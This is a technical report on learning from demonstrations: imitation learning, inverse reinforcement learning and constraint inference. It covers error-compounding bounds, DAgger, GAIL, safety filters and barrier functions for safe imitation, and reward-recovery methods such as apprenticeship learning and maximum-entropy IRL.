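# Imitation Learning, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Inference: Copying an Expert's Performance or Recovering the Limits It Respects

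## What can be learned from watching an expert

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a program learns about a task from recordings of an *expert* that already performs it, such as a human driver or an older control program. A *demonstration* is one recorded sequence of the expert's situations and actions. The approach is attractive when a task is easier to show than to specify. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that a mathematical statement of what a robot should achieve is hard to get right, and that an optimiser can exploit a flawed one in undesirable ways.

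A program can learn different things from recordings of a driver crossing a city. Imitation learning trains a *policy*, a rule for acting, such as turning right at a certain junction. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a *reward*, a numerical measure of what the driver is after, such as fast roads and few stop signs. Gammelli and colleagues separate these two families of methods by whether they learn what the expert does or what the expert is after. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning or inverse constraint learning, infers a *constraint*, a limit on permissible driving that applies on any errand. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives the example of not driving through the scene of an accident.

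The natural test of a policy is how much reward it earns, but a constraint is useful if it still holds when the task changes or a different car is on the road. A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step $t$, the agent is in a *state* $s_t$ and takes an *action* $a_t$. The state includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next; for a car, this would include its position, speed and nearby traffic. The *dynamics* of the environment give the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that find a policy that yields high reward through experience of the environment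 and its rewards.

The *return* of a policy is the total reward one can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write returns this way, but for tasks of fixed length and without the discount. The notation is useful because the second argument of $J$ can be any function of state and action. If that function measures damage instead of reward, $J$ is the policy's expected damage.

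One more quantity turns up everywhere in this literature. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1, so the return, scaled by the same factor, is a weighted average of the rewards, $(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi,r) = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) states this identity for both rewards and costs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function of the form $r(s,a)$. A set of demonstrations is in effect a sample of the expert's occupancy measure. It shows where the expert goes, how often, and what the expert does there, but it contains no rewards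 or prohibitions.

### Two paths and a constraint

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that the rest of this report will use. An agent has to get from a start to a goal. A short path through a state X earns a return of 10, and a long path that avoids X earns 9. These returns cover the whole path and include any discounting. Every demonstration follows the long path, so judged by reward alone, the expert gives up a return of 1 on each trip.

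Perhaps X is off limits. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard way to write that down. Csaba Szepesvári, in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), describes it as an MDP with several reward functions, of which one sets the objective and the rest restrict the policies. The restricting functions usually go by the name of costs. With a single cost $c(s,a) \geq 0$ and a threshold $\epsilon$, the problem is

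$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \leq \epsilon$$

If $\epsilon = 0$, the constraint is *hard*: since costs are never negative, a policy satisfies it only by incurring no cost at all. If $\epsilon > 0$, the constraint is *soft*. It limits the expected cost, so the agent may occasionally enter a very costly state, as long as the chance of doing so is small enough. Chou and colleagues are describing a hard constraint when they write that a car must avoid collisions and not simply incur a penalty for them. Yue and colleagues note that soft constraints allow for randomness in the environment. On an icy road, for example, there may be no policy with an expected cost of exactly zero.

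If each pass through X has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the best policy with $\epsilon = 0$ is the expert's, which always takes the long path and has a return of 9. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the best policy tosses a fair coin at the fork, so it passes through X on half its trips and averages 9.5. An expert that was allowed to do this but never passed through X would earn less reward than it could, so if the expert is good, the recordings suggest the hard version of the constraint, $\epsilon = 0$.

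### The price of a constraint

Algorithms for ordinary MDPs maximise a single quantity. The usual way to bring a CMDP within their reach is to turn the constraint into a price, by means of the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi, r) - \lambda\,\big(J(\pi, c) - \epsilon\big) = J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) + \lambda\epsilon$$

The number $\lambda \geq 0$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\epsilon$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising $L$ over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. Kim and colleagues give a procedure for finding the right $\lambda$. It starts at $\lambda = 0$, finds the best policy for $r - \lambda c$, and measures that policy's cost. If the cost exceeds the threshold, the procedure raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess; if the cost is below the threshold, it lowers $\lambda$, though never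 below zero. It then repeats these steps with the new $\lambda$.

In the two-path example with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the short path wins by 10 to 9 at $\lambda = 0$, but its cost of 1 is 0.5 above the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the short path is worth less than 9 and the policy switches to the long path. That path's cost of 0 is 0.5 below the threshold, so $\lambda$ falls until the short path wins again. The policy keeps alternating for as long as the procedure runs. The right answer is a fair coin toss between the paths, but no $\lambda$ makes it the single best policy, and even at $\lambda = 1$ it only ties with every other mixture of the two. The procedure of Kim and colleagues avoids this problem by returning a policy drawn at random from all those it has produced. With a constant step size, the two paths appear about equally often, so after enough rounds the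 draw is close to a fair coin toss.

Liu and colleagues cite a result that there is no duality gap here, which means that at the right multiplier the best value of the penalised problem equals the best value of the constrained one. On the two paths both are 9.5, at $\lambda = 1$. But equal values do not guarantee that the right policy is the only one that maximises the penalised reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that constrained MDPs belong to a class of problems that stationary reward functions (those that depend only on state and action) cannot in general express. With the hard constraint, this difficulty does not arise on this map, because any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the long path the only optimal one.

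### Forward and inverse problems

All of this concerns the *forward problem*, in which somebody supplies a reward, and perhaps a cost and a threshold, and an algorithm finds the behaviour that does best. The *inverse problem* starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward or constraint that would explain it. Chou and colleagues treat each demonstration as an optimal, or nearly optimal, solution to a constrained optimisation problem. IRL finds the objective of that problem given its constraints, and their method finds the constraints given the objective. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) draws the same parallel between IRL, which looks for a reward that explains what the expert does, and constraint inference, which looks for constraints that the expert implicitly satisfies.

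Yue and colleagues formalize the inverse problem for constraints. Its inputs are the reward, the expert's policy, and a CMDP without its cost function. A cost function is *feasible* if adding it to the CMDP makes the expert's policy optimal. In the example of the two paths, a cost of 1 on X with $\epsilon = 0$ is feasible, but a cost of zero everywhere is not, because the expert would then have gone through X.

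Assuming that the reward is known is a strong assumption. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that many combinations of a reward and a constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so fixing the reward narrows the search. Even with the reward fixed, more than one constraint can explain the demonstrations.

Solving an inverse problem involves solving forward problems, because testing whether a candidate reward or constraint explains the expert requires computing the behaviour it would produce. In most versions of IRL, as Kim and colleagues describe them, an outer loop proposes a reward and an inner loop runs reinforcement learning on it. In their constraint learner, the outer loop proposes a constraint instead, and the inner loop runs constrained reinforcement learning. Both methods therefore produce a policy as well, even when only the reward or constraint is wanted.

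### What the names cover

This by-product has made the terminology somewhat confusing. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues uses "imitation learning" to cover both behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action from the state, and IRL. Kim and colleagues state the goal of IRL as a policy that performs as well as the expert's, whatever the true reward is. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) presents a method that sounds like constraint inference but outputs a policy, trained to comply with constraints the demonstrations exhibit.

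It is more useful to sort the methods by what someone keeps after training. In imitation learning, as the term is used here, they keep a policy that behaves as the expert does, whether or not training also produced a reward. This places it with *forward control*, Yue and colleagues' term for ordinary reinforcement learning, because people judge the policy by the return it earns. The grouping is imperfect, since behaviour cloning maximises the likelihood of the expert's recorded actions rather than a return. Apprenticeship learning, an early form of IRL, does fit a reward, but the guarantee that Gammelli and colleagues derive for it is that the policy comes close to the expert's performance even if the fitted reward is wrong. Someone who uses IRL to recover the reward keeps it to train other policies, and someone who uses constraint inference keeps the constraint.

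An experiment by Yue and colleagues illustrates why the products need separate tests. They scored constraint learners on the reward earned, the cost incurred, and the overlap between the inferred constraint and the true one. In four small grid worlds, policies trained under the inferred constraint gradually came to perform like policies trained under the true one. Yet in two of the four, the overlap levelled off short of a full match, because the method looks for the smallest constraint that explains the expert, and some of the forbidden cells did not affect the expert's best route. The inferred constraint was good enough to train a controller for that task, but it missed some forbidden cells, and an agent given a new task could go straight through one of them.

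Imitation is also hard to reuse across tasks. Hugessen and colleagues, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), grant that imitation is attractive because the expert's safety preferences are already in the data. But each new task needs new demonstrations. For safety-critical work with imperfect expert data, they would prefer to learn only the safety preferences.

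### What the long path could mean

An imitation learning policy that copies the recordings takes the long path at the fork, earns 9 and never touches X. But the recordings contain no state that lies only on the short path, and they don't show why the expert didn't take it. If a landslide closes the long path, or a gust of wind pushes the agent onto the short one, the policy has no example to copy.

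IRL has to find a reward that makes the long path the best choice, or at least a likely one. The original reward favours the short path by 10 to 9, so the learner must add a correction worth more than 1 in favour of the long path. The correction could be 1.01 or 1,000, and it could be a penalty on X or a bonus somewhere along the long path. All of these lead to the same behaviour on this map, so the demonstrations don't show which one is correct.

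Constraint inference takes as given that the short path earns 10 and the expert's path earns 9. Since the expert gave up 1, presumably something on the short path is forbidden. But the label X comes from whoever drew the map, and nothing in the recordings distinguishes X from the states just before and after it on the short path. A prohibition on any of the three would explain the expert's choice equally well. The expert could also have made the same choice because they merely dislike X or have never heard of the short path.

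## Imitation learning: copying the expert's behaviour

Behaviour cloning, the most direct form of imitation, is ordinary supervised learning on the expert's recorded states and actions. Given $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, training usually minimises the log loss,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

which is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the expert actually did. Training needs no reward, no access to the environment and no further help from the expert. (Supervised fine-tuning of a language model minimises the same loss.)

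The weak point is that the clone's own actions can lead it into states that the expert never reached and the training data therefore doesn't cover. If a driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings never show a car with two wheels on the verge. A clone that drifts there has no example to follow, so it is likely to make another mistake and move even further from the states it was trained on.

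### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the clone picks a different action with average probability $\varepsilon$ (an error rate here, not a cost threshold). Let $c$ be any cost function that charges between 0 and 1 per step, and let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected total over $T$ steps, without discounting. Then

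$$J(\hat\pi, c) \;\leq\; J(\pi_E, c) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The argument is short if the expert is deterministic. Run the clone and the expert side by side, from the same start and with the same luck. Until they first disagree they are in the same states, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the clone's error rate on the expert's states at that step. From then on the bound assumes the worst, a cost of 1 on every remaining step, and there are at most $T$ of those. The extra cost is at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t T$, and since the $\varepsilon_t$ average to $\varepsilon$, this is $T^2\varepsilon$.

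With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is also the maximum possible cost, so an accuracy of 99% guarantees nothing. The bound is somewhat loose. If the clone errs with probability 0.01 at every step, and every step from the first error onwards has a cost of 1, the expected cost is about 37. This is still high for a policy that is right 99% of the time. If each error had a cost of 1 and no later consequences, the expected cost would be only $\varepsilon T = 1$.

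### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, as a remedy. It starts like behaviour cloning, with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. The algorithm then runs that policy, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert what it would have done in each of them. It adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeats. At the end it returns the policy that did best in validation. In the early rounds the expert can take some of the actions itself, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

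The guarantee for a policy trained this way depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time, from the first step to the last. Each replacement changes one action, in a state the learner itself has reached, and adds at most $u$ if the learner and expert disagree there. Over $T$ steps the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For $u = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 1 instead of 100.

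This $\varepsilon$ is an error rate on the learner's own states, which are often harder than the expert's, so the two bounds aren't directly comparable. Also, $u$ is small only if the expert could recover from the learner's mistake. On a wide road the expert could straighten the car within a second or two, but beside a cliff one wrong turn may ruin the rest of the trip, in which case $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is back at 100. The bound is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

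DAgger fills some of the gaps that a fixed set of recordings leaves. In the two-path example, a half-trained policy that strays onto the short path would collect the expert's advice there. But this requires letting the policy stray and having an expert available to advise it. Ross and colleagues could do both in video games. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

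### Matching where the expert goes

Adversarial imitation requires interaction with the environment but no further input from the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inferring a reward from the demonstrations and then training a policy on it produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. They propose an algorithm, GAIL, to train a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

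GAIL alternates between training two neural networks, a policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the learner and not the expert. Each round runs the current policy in the environment, improves the discriminator on the fresh data, and then takes one step of reinforcement learning with $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost. That cost is high where the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert, so the policy moves towards behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrations. Since the policy is trained to reduce the total cost over a trajectory, it also learns to avoid actions that look harmless now but lead to unfamiliar states later.

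Matching the demonstrations exactly would be a mistake when there are finitely many of them. Most states in a large environment never appear in the demonstrations, and Ho and Ermon note that an exactly matching policy would have to avoid all these states simply because the data doesn't include them. The discriminator reduces this problem because it is a network that generalises between similar states.

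Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a three-dimensional humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed about as much experience of the environment as training the expert by reinforcement learning had, so it reduces the need for demonstrations but not for trial and error.

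### Does a longer task really need more demonstrations?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent gap between cloning and DAgger on long tasks came from the analysis. Researchers had long taken the quadratic bound to mean that cloning is inherently worse on such tasks. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, but the number of demonstrations, $n$, is what matters in practice, so one also has to know how fast $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The older analysis bounds the average error per step, which falls roughly as $1/n$ however long the demonstrations are, and then multiplies by $T^2$.

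Foster and colleagues instead look at the probability that the clone departs from the expert *anywhere* in a trajectory. If the total reward always lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's expected loss is at most $R$ times this probability, because a trajectory without a departure earns exactly what the expert earns. Minimising the log loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories, and this makes the probability of any departure fall as $1/n$, with no factor of $T$. For a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the result is that with probability at least 95%,

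$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\hat\pi, r) \;\leq\; \frac{8R\,\ln(40\,|\Pi|)}{n}$$

With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most about 8.5% of $R$, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, as it does for DAgger in favourable cases. Foster and colleagues prove that no method, interactive or not, can improve on this bound in general.

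The result requires the policy to share its parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural network policies do. With separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and DAgger can regain its advantage. If the expert's actions are partly random, the loss may fall only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $T^2$, even for interactive methods. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss as a fraction of the achievable reward did not grow with the horizon.

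The argument fails when actions are continuous. A clone never reproduces a steering angle exactly, so it departs from the expert at the first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct systems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out by themselves, yet any smooth, deterministic clone makes errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. They use two possible systems, each with its own expert, that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Imitating one expert well destabilises the other system. When they simulated such a system, sending no control input eventually did better than any learned policy. This is a worst case, and the walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, evidently isn't one. But it helps to explain some common practices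 in robotics, since the error growth can be avoided by policies that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") or draw from a complex distribution of actions, or by demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone can't help.

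Experts also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and a learner that should do as well as the expert would without these slips. A learner that has only recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, the inverse of the probability that a $T$-step recording contains no slip. At $\eta = 0.05$ and 100 steps, only about 0.6% of recordings are free of slips. If the learner knows how the slips arise and can ask the same expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only as $T^2$.

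The other common violation of the conditions is a learner too small to represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that an interactive learner then only needs to represent the expert's *value function*, the total reward to expect after each action if the expert carries on from there. This can be much simpler than the policy. For example, if an expert chooses arbitrarily among equally good routes, its choices are hard to copy, but a learner can perform as well by taking any of those routes. They prove that representing the value function is not enough in general when the learner has only recordings of the expert. In their experiments, the interactive method outperformed cloning and DAgger by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

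So the case for interaction is stronger than it looked in 2024, but it depends more on imperfect experts and limited learners than on the length of the task. These theorems don't replace testing the policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, warns that a low loss on held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee success at the task, and recommends also running the policy through complete tasks.

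### How much safety an imitator inherits

All these bounds hold for any suitable cost function, including one that nobody has written down. If the expert avoids damage, a policy that behaves enough like the expert will mostly avoid it too. The occupancy measure makes this precise. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, or equivalently the largest gap between the shares of time that expert and imitator spend in any set of states and actions. For a cost between 0 and $C_{\max}$, now with discounting,

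$$\big|J(\pi,c) - J(\pi_E,c)\big| = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho^{\pi}(s,a)-\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)\Big| \;\leq\; \frac{\delta\, C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The equality is the identity between costs and occupancies that Ho and Ermon also use, and the inequality follows from the definition of $\delta$.

For $\delta = 0.01$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is one unit of cost. An imitator can reach this bound by performing one forbidden action on the first step of every trip and otherwise spending its time exactly as the expert does. The first step makes up $1-\gamma$, or 1%, of discounted time, so $\delta$ is only 0.01 even though the imitator violates the constraint on every trip. To bring the bound down to 0.01, the occupancies would have to agree to within 0.0001. Guaranteeing that the imitator satisfies a hard constraint generally requires $\delta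 = 0$.

The bound also applies only when the imitator faces the same dynamics and starting states as the expert did. If the road is icy, or a landslide has closed the long path, the imitator's occupancy measure changes, and its earlier closeness to the expert's does not bound the new cost.

### When someone supplies the constraint

If the constraint is known, the policy need not rely on inheriting it from the expert. A *safety filter* between the policy and the machine can replace any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Only the filtered actions are guaranteed to be safe, so the filter has to stay in place after training. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, instead use the filter during training to produce a policy that can drive without it.

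Cao and Borrelli's test uses a simulated race car on an L-shaped track. The expert is a controller that plans ahead by optimisation. It is fast, but in about a quarter of episodes it leaves the permitted area or turns more than 90 degrees off course. The filter uses a model of the car and the track to predict 15 steps ahead. It accepts an action if the car could take it, then brake and steer for the centre line, without leaving the track during those steps. All the learned policies were trained on data collected with DAgger, including those that Cao and Borrelli call plain behaviour cloning, and all were tested without the filter.

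| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Clone of the expert | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus a penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved training | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The fourth row directly measures how much of the expert's safety its clone inherits. The filtered expert never broke the rules, and its clone broke them in one episode out of fifteen.

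The penalty method adds the size of the safety violation, multiplied by a weight, to the imitation loss. It is sensitive to that weight. Raising it a hundredfold from its best value slowed the laps and *increased* the share of episodes with violations to about 21%. Interleaved training handles imitation and safety in separate steps. After each training step towards the expert's actions, it takes up to eight steps that pull the network's own actions towards their filtered versions, which it recomputes before every step. All seven of its remaining violations came from two of the six training runs.

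Cao and Borrelli prove that such a scheme converges to safe actions on the training states under certain conditions, but they report that these conditions fail in the racing task, where the filter corrects only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps. The benefit seems to come from the data. When they trained an ordinary clone from scratch on the states and expert actions gathered during an interleaved run, it had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for a clone trained on data from a plain run. A policy that is safer early on visits different states, and the expert's actions in those states are more useful for training. A 1% violation rate is a good result, though Cao and Borrelli still regard a filter at run time as a sensible fallback.

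### A barrier learned during imitation

The filter in the racing experiment needed the track boundaries and a model of the car. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, try to learn the safety condition along with the policy. They borrow the *control barrier function* from control theory, a function $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such that from every state some action leads to a next state $s'$ with

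$$h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s)) \geq 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$, for example, $h$ can fall by at most a tenth of its value per step, so an agent that satisfies the condition slows its approach to the boundary and never crosses it.

The method is adversarial imitation with the left-hand side of this condition as the discriminator. Training raises $h$ on the expert's states and lowers it on the learner's. The method needs no record of the expert's actions and no labels for unsafe states, but it does need a hand-picked $\alpha$, a simulator for the learner to practise in, and an input to the discriminator indicating whether an obstacle occupies the spot under the robot. It also assumes that everything the expert does is safe and everything the learner does is unsafe.

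That assumption makes it doubtful that $h$ represents the expert's constraint. In the hardware experiment, the demonstrations came from a room without obstacles, so they can't have shown the expert avoiding any. The robot probably learned to avoid obstacles because an occupied spot appeared only in the learner's data. $h$ separates expert-like states from the rest, and Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that it may rule out safe behaviour that the demonstrations don't include.

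The barrier worked well for avoiding collisions. In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent in training, GAIL collided in 20.5% of runs on average and GAIL with the barrier in none. On a small physical car, over 20 trials each, GAIL collided 10 times and a planning-based imitator 6 times, while the versions with the barrier had no collisions. The planning-based version with the barrier reached the goal in 13 trials, but GAIL with the barrier reached it only once, and avoiding obstacles is easier for a car that doesn't reach its goal. Another adversarial method, AIRL, also had no collisions in the maze without a barrier, which Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute to the form of its reward. They didn't test AIRL on the car, so it is unclear how much the barrier was needed to prevent collisions there.

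### What a clone leaves out

In the two-path example, nobody can tell from a clone or from GAIL's discriminator why the expert took the long path. Once the learner matches the expert exactly, the best possible discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so GAIL doesn't recover the reward. This is presumably part of why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

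A new goal is a problem for a similar reason. A clone that is given the goal as an extra input and trained on demonstrations for many goals may cope with new ones that resemble them. But if the best route to a new goal runs past X, and no demonstration went that way, the clone has learned nothing that would make it go around X.

Imitation also can't be relied on to beat the expert. A clone sometimes does, as in the racing experiment, where it was faster than the expert and less likely to leave the track. But imitation aims only to match the expert, and a policy with the expert's occupancy measure earns exactly the expert's return. If X is in fact harmless, a perfect imitator will still earn 9 when it could have earned 10. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recordings that include the rewards, can do better than the behaviour it learns from. But according to *Simplifying Constraint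 Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it can't ensure that the improved policy still respects the expert's constraints unless someone supplies the constraint function or marks the violations in the data.

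## Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering the expert's reward

IRL tries to recover the expert's goal, which a clone leaves out. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the basic problem of finding the reward that a given optimal policy maximises when the dynamics are known. They had two uses in mind. An engineer could use the reward to train a skilled controller, and a scientist could use it to find out what an animal or a person is optimising. Many rewards that are good enough for the engineer would mislead the scientist about what that animal or person is optimising.

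### The condition a reward must meet

In the simplest case there are finitely many states, the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's whole policy, and the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $V$ list the expected return from each state if the expert carries on from there, so that $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$ and in every state,

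$$P_{a_1} V \;\geq\; P_a V, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0$$

Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the Bellman optimality condition, which says that an optimal action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate reward $R(s)$ is the same for every action, so the choice between actions depends only on the values of the next states.

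On the two-path map, the original reward fails this test at the fork, since the short path is worth 10 and the long path 9. A reward of zero everywhere passes because it makes $V$ and both sides of the inequality zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Any constant reward passes for the same reason.

To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell add their own preferences for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. They look for one under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, while limiting the size of the rewards and adding a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. This selects an answer, but the demonstrations support it no more than the others. The method also works poorly for imperfect experts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the objection that margin methods assume the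 demonstrated behaviour is clearly best and require it to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. That assumption doesn't hold for an expert who takes the long path on only 8 trips out of 10.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get a good policy without settling which reward is right. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$ of $k$ known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the right-hand lane. The weights $w$ are unknown. The return of a policy is then

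$$J(\pi,\, w\cdot\phi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

and the vector $\mu(\pi)$ goes by the name of *feature expectations*. If a policy's feature expectations are within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's, its return is within $\tau$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. This is the same idea as matching occupancy measures, except that the learner has to match only $k$ numbers instead of one for every state and action.

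The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin. If that margin is at most $\tau$, it stops. Otherwise it solves the forward problem for those weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. When it stops, for any weights, including the expert's true ones, at least one policy on the list falls short of the expert by at most $\tau$. A person can then pick a policy by inspection, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

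Abbeel and Ng also derive a bound on how many demonstrations are enough. With 15 features, the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the maximum possible return with 95% probability. They needed far fewer in their experiments. In a driving simulator, also with 15 features, one of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies reproduced every style, at least qualitatively. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the human driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%.

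The fitted weights mostly make sense. Collisions get a weight of −0.077 for the careful driver and +0.234 for the aggressive one. For a third driver, who kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the weight was +0.009, a slight reward for colliding. Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### The maximum-entropy model

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and the matching condition gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the expert's average features and is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

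$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\big(\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}}\big)$$

where $f_{\text{path}}$ is the total of each feature along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent is simply the path's total reward. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's odds by $e \approx 2.72$. This gives the learner a model of an expert who usually, but not always, takes the better path.

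Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood means repeating two steps. The first solves the forward problem for the current weights. A backward pass from the goal sums the exponentiated rewards of all remaining paths from each state, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each state. The second step updates the reward using the gradient of the log likelihood, which is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's. A feature's weight therefore rises if the expert's total is higher than the model's and falls if it is lower. With deterministic dynamics the problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

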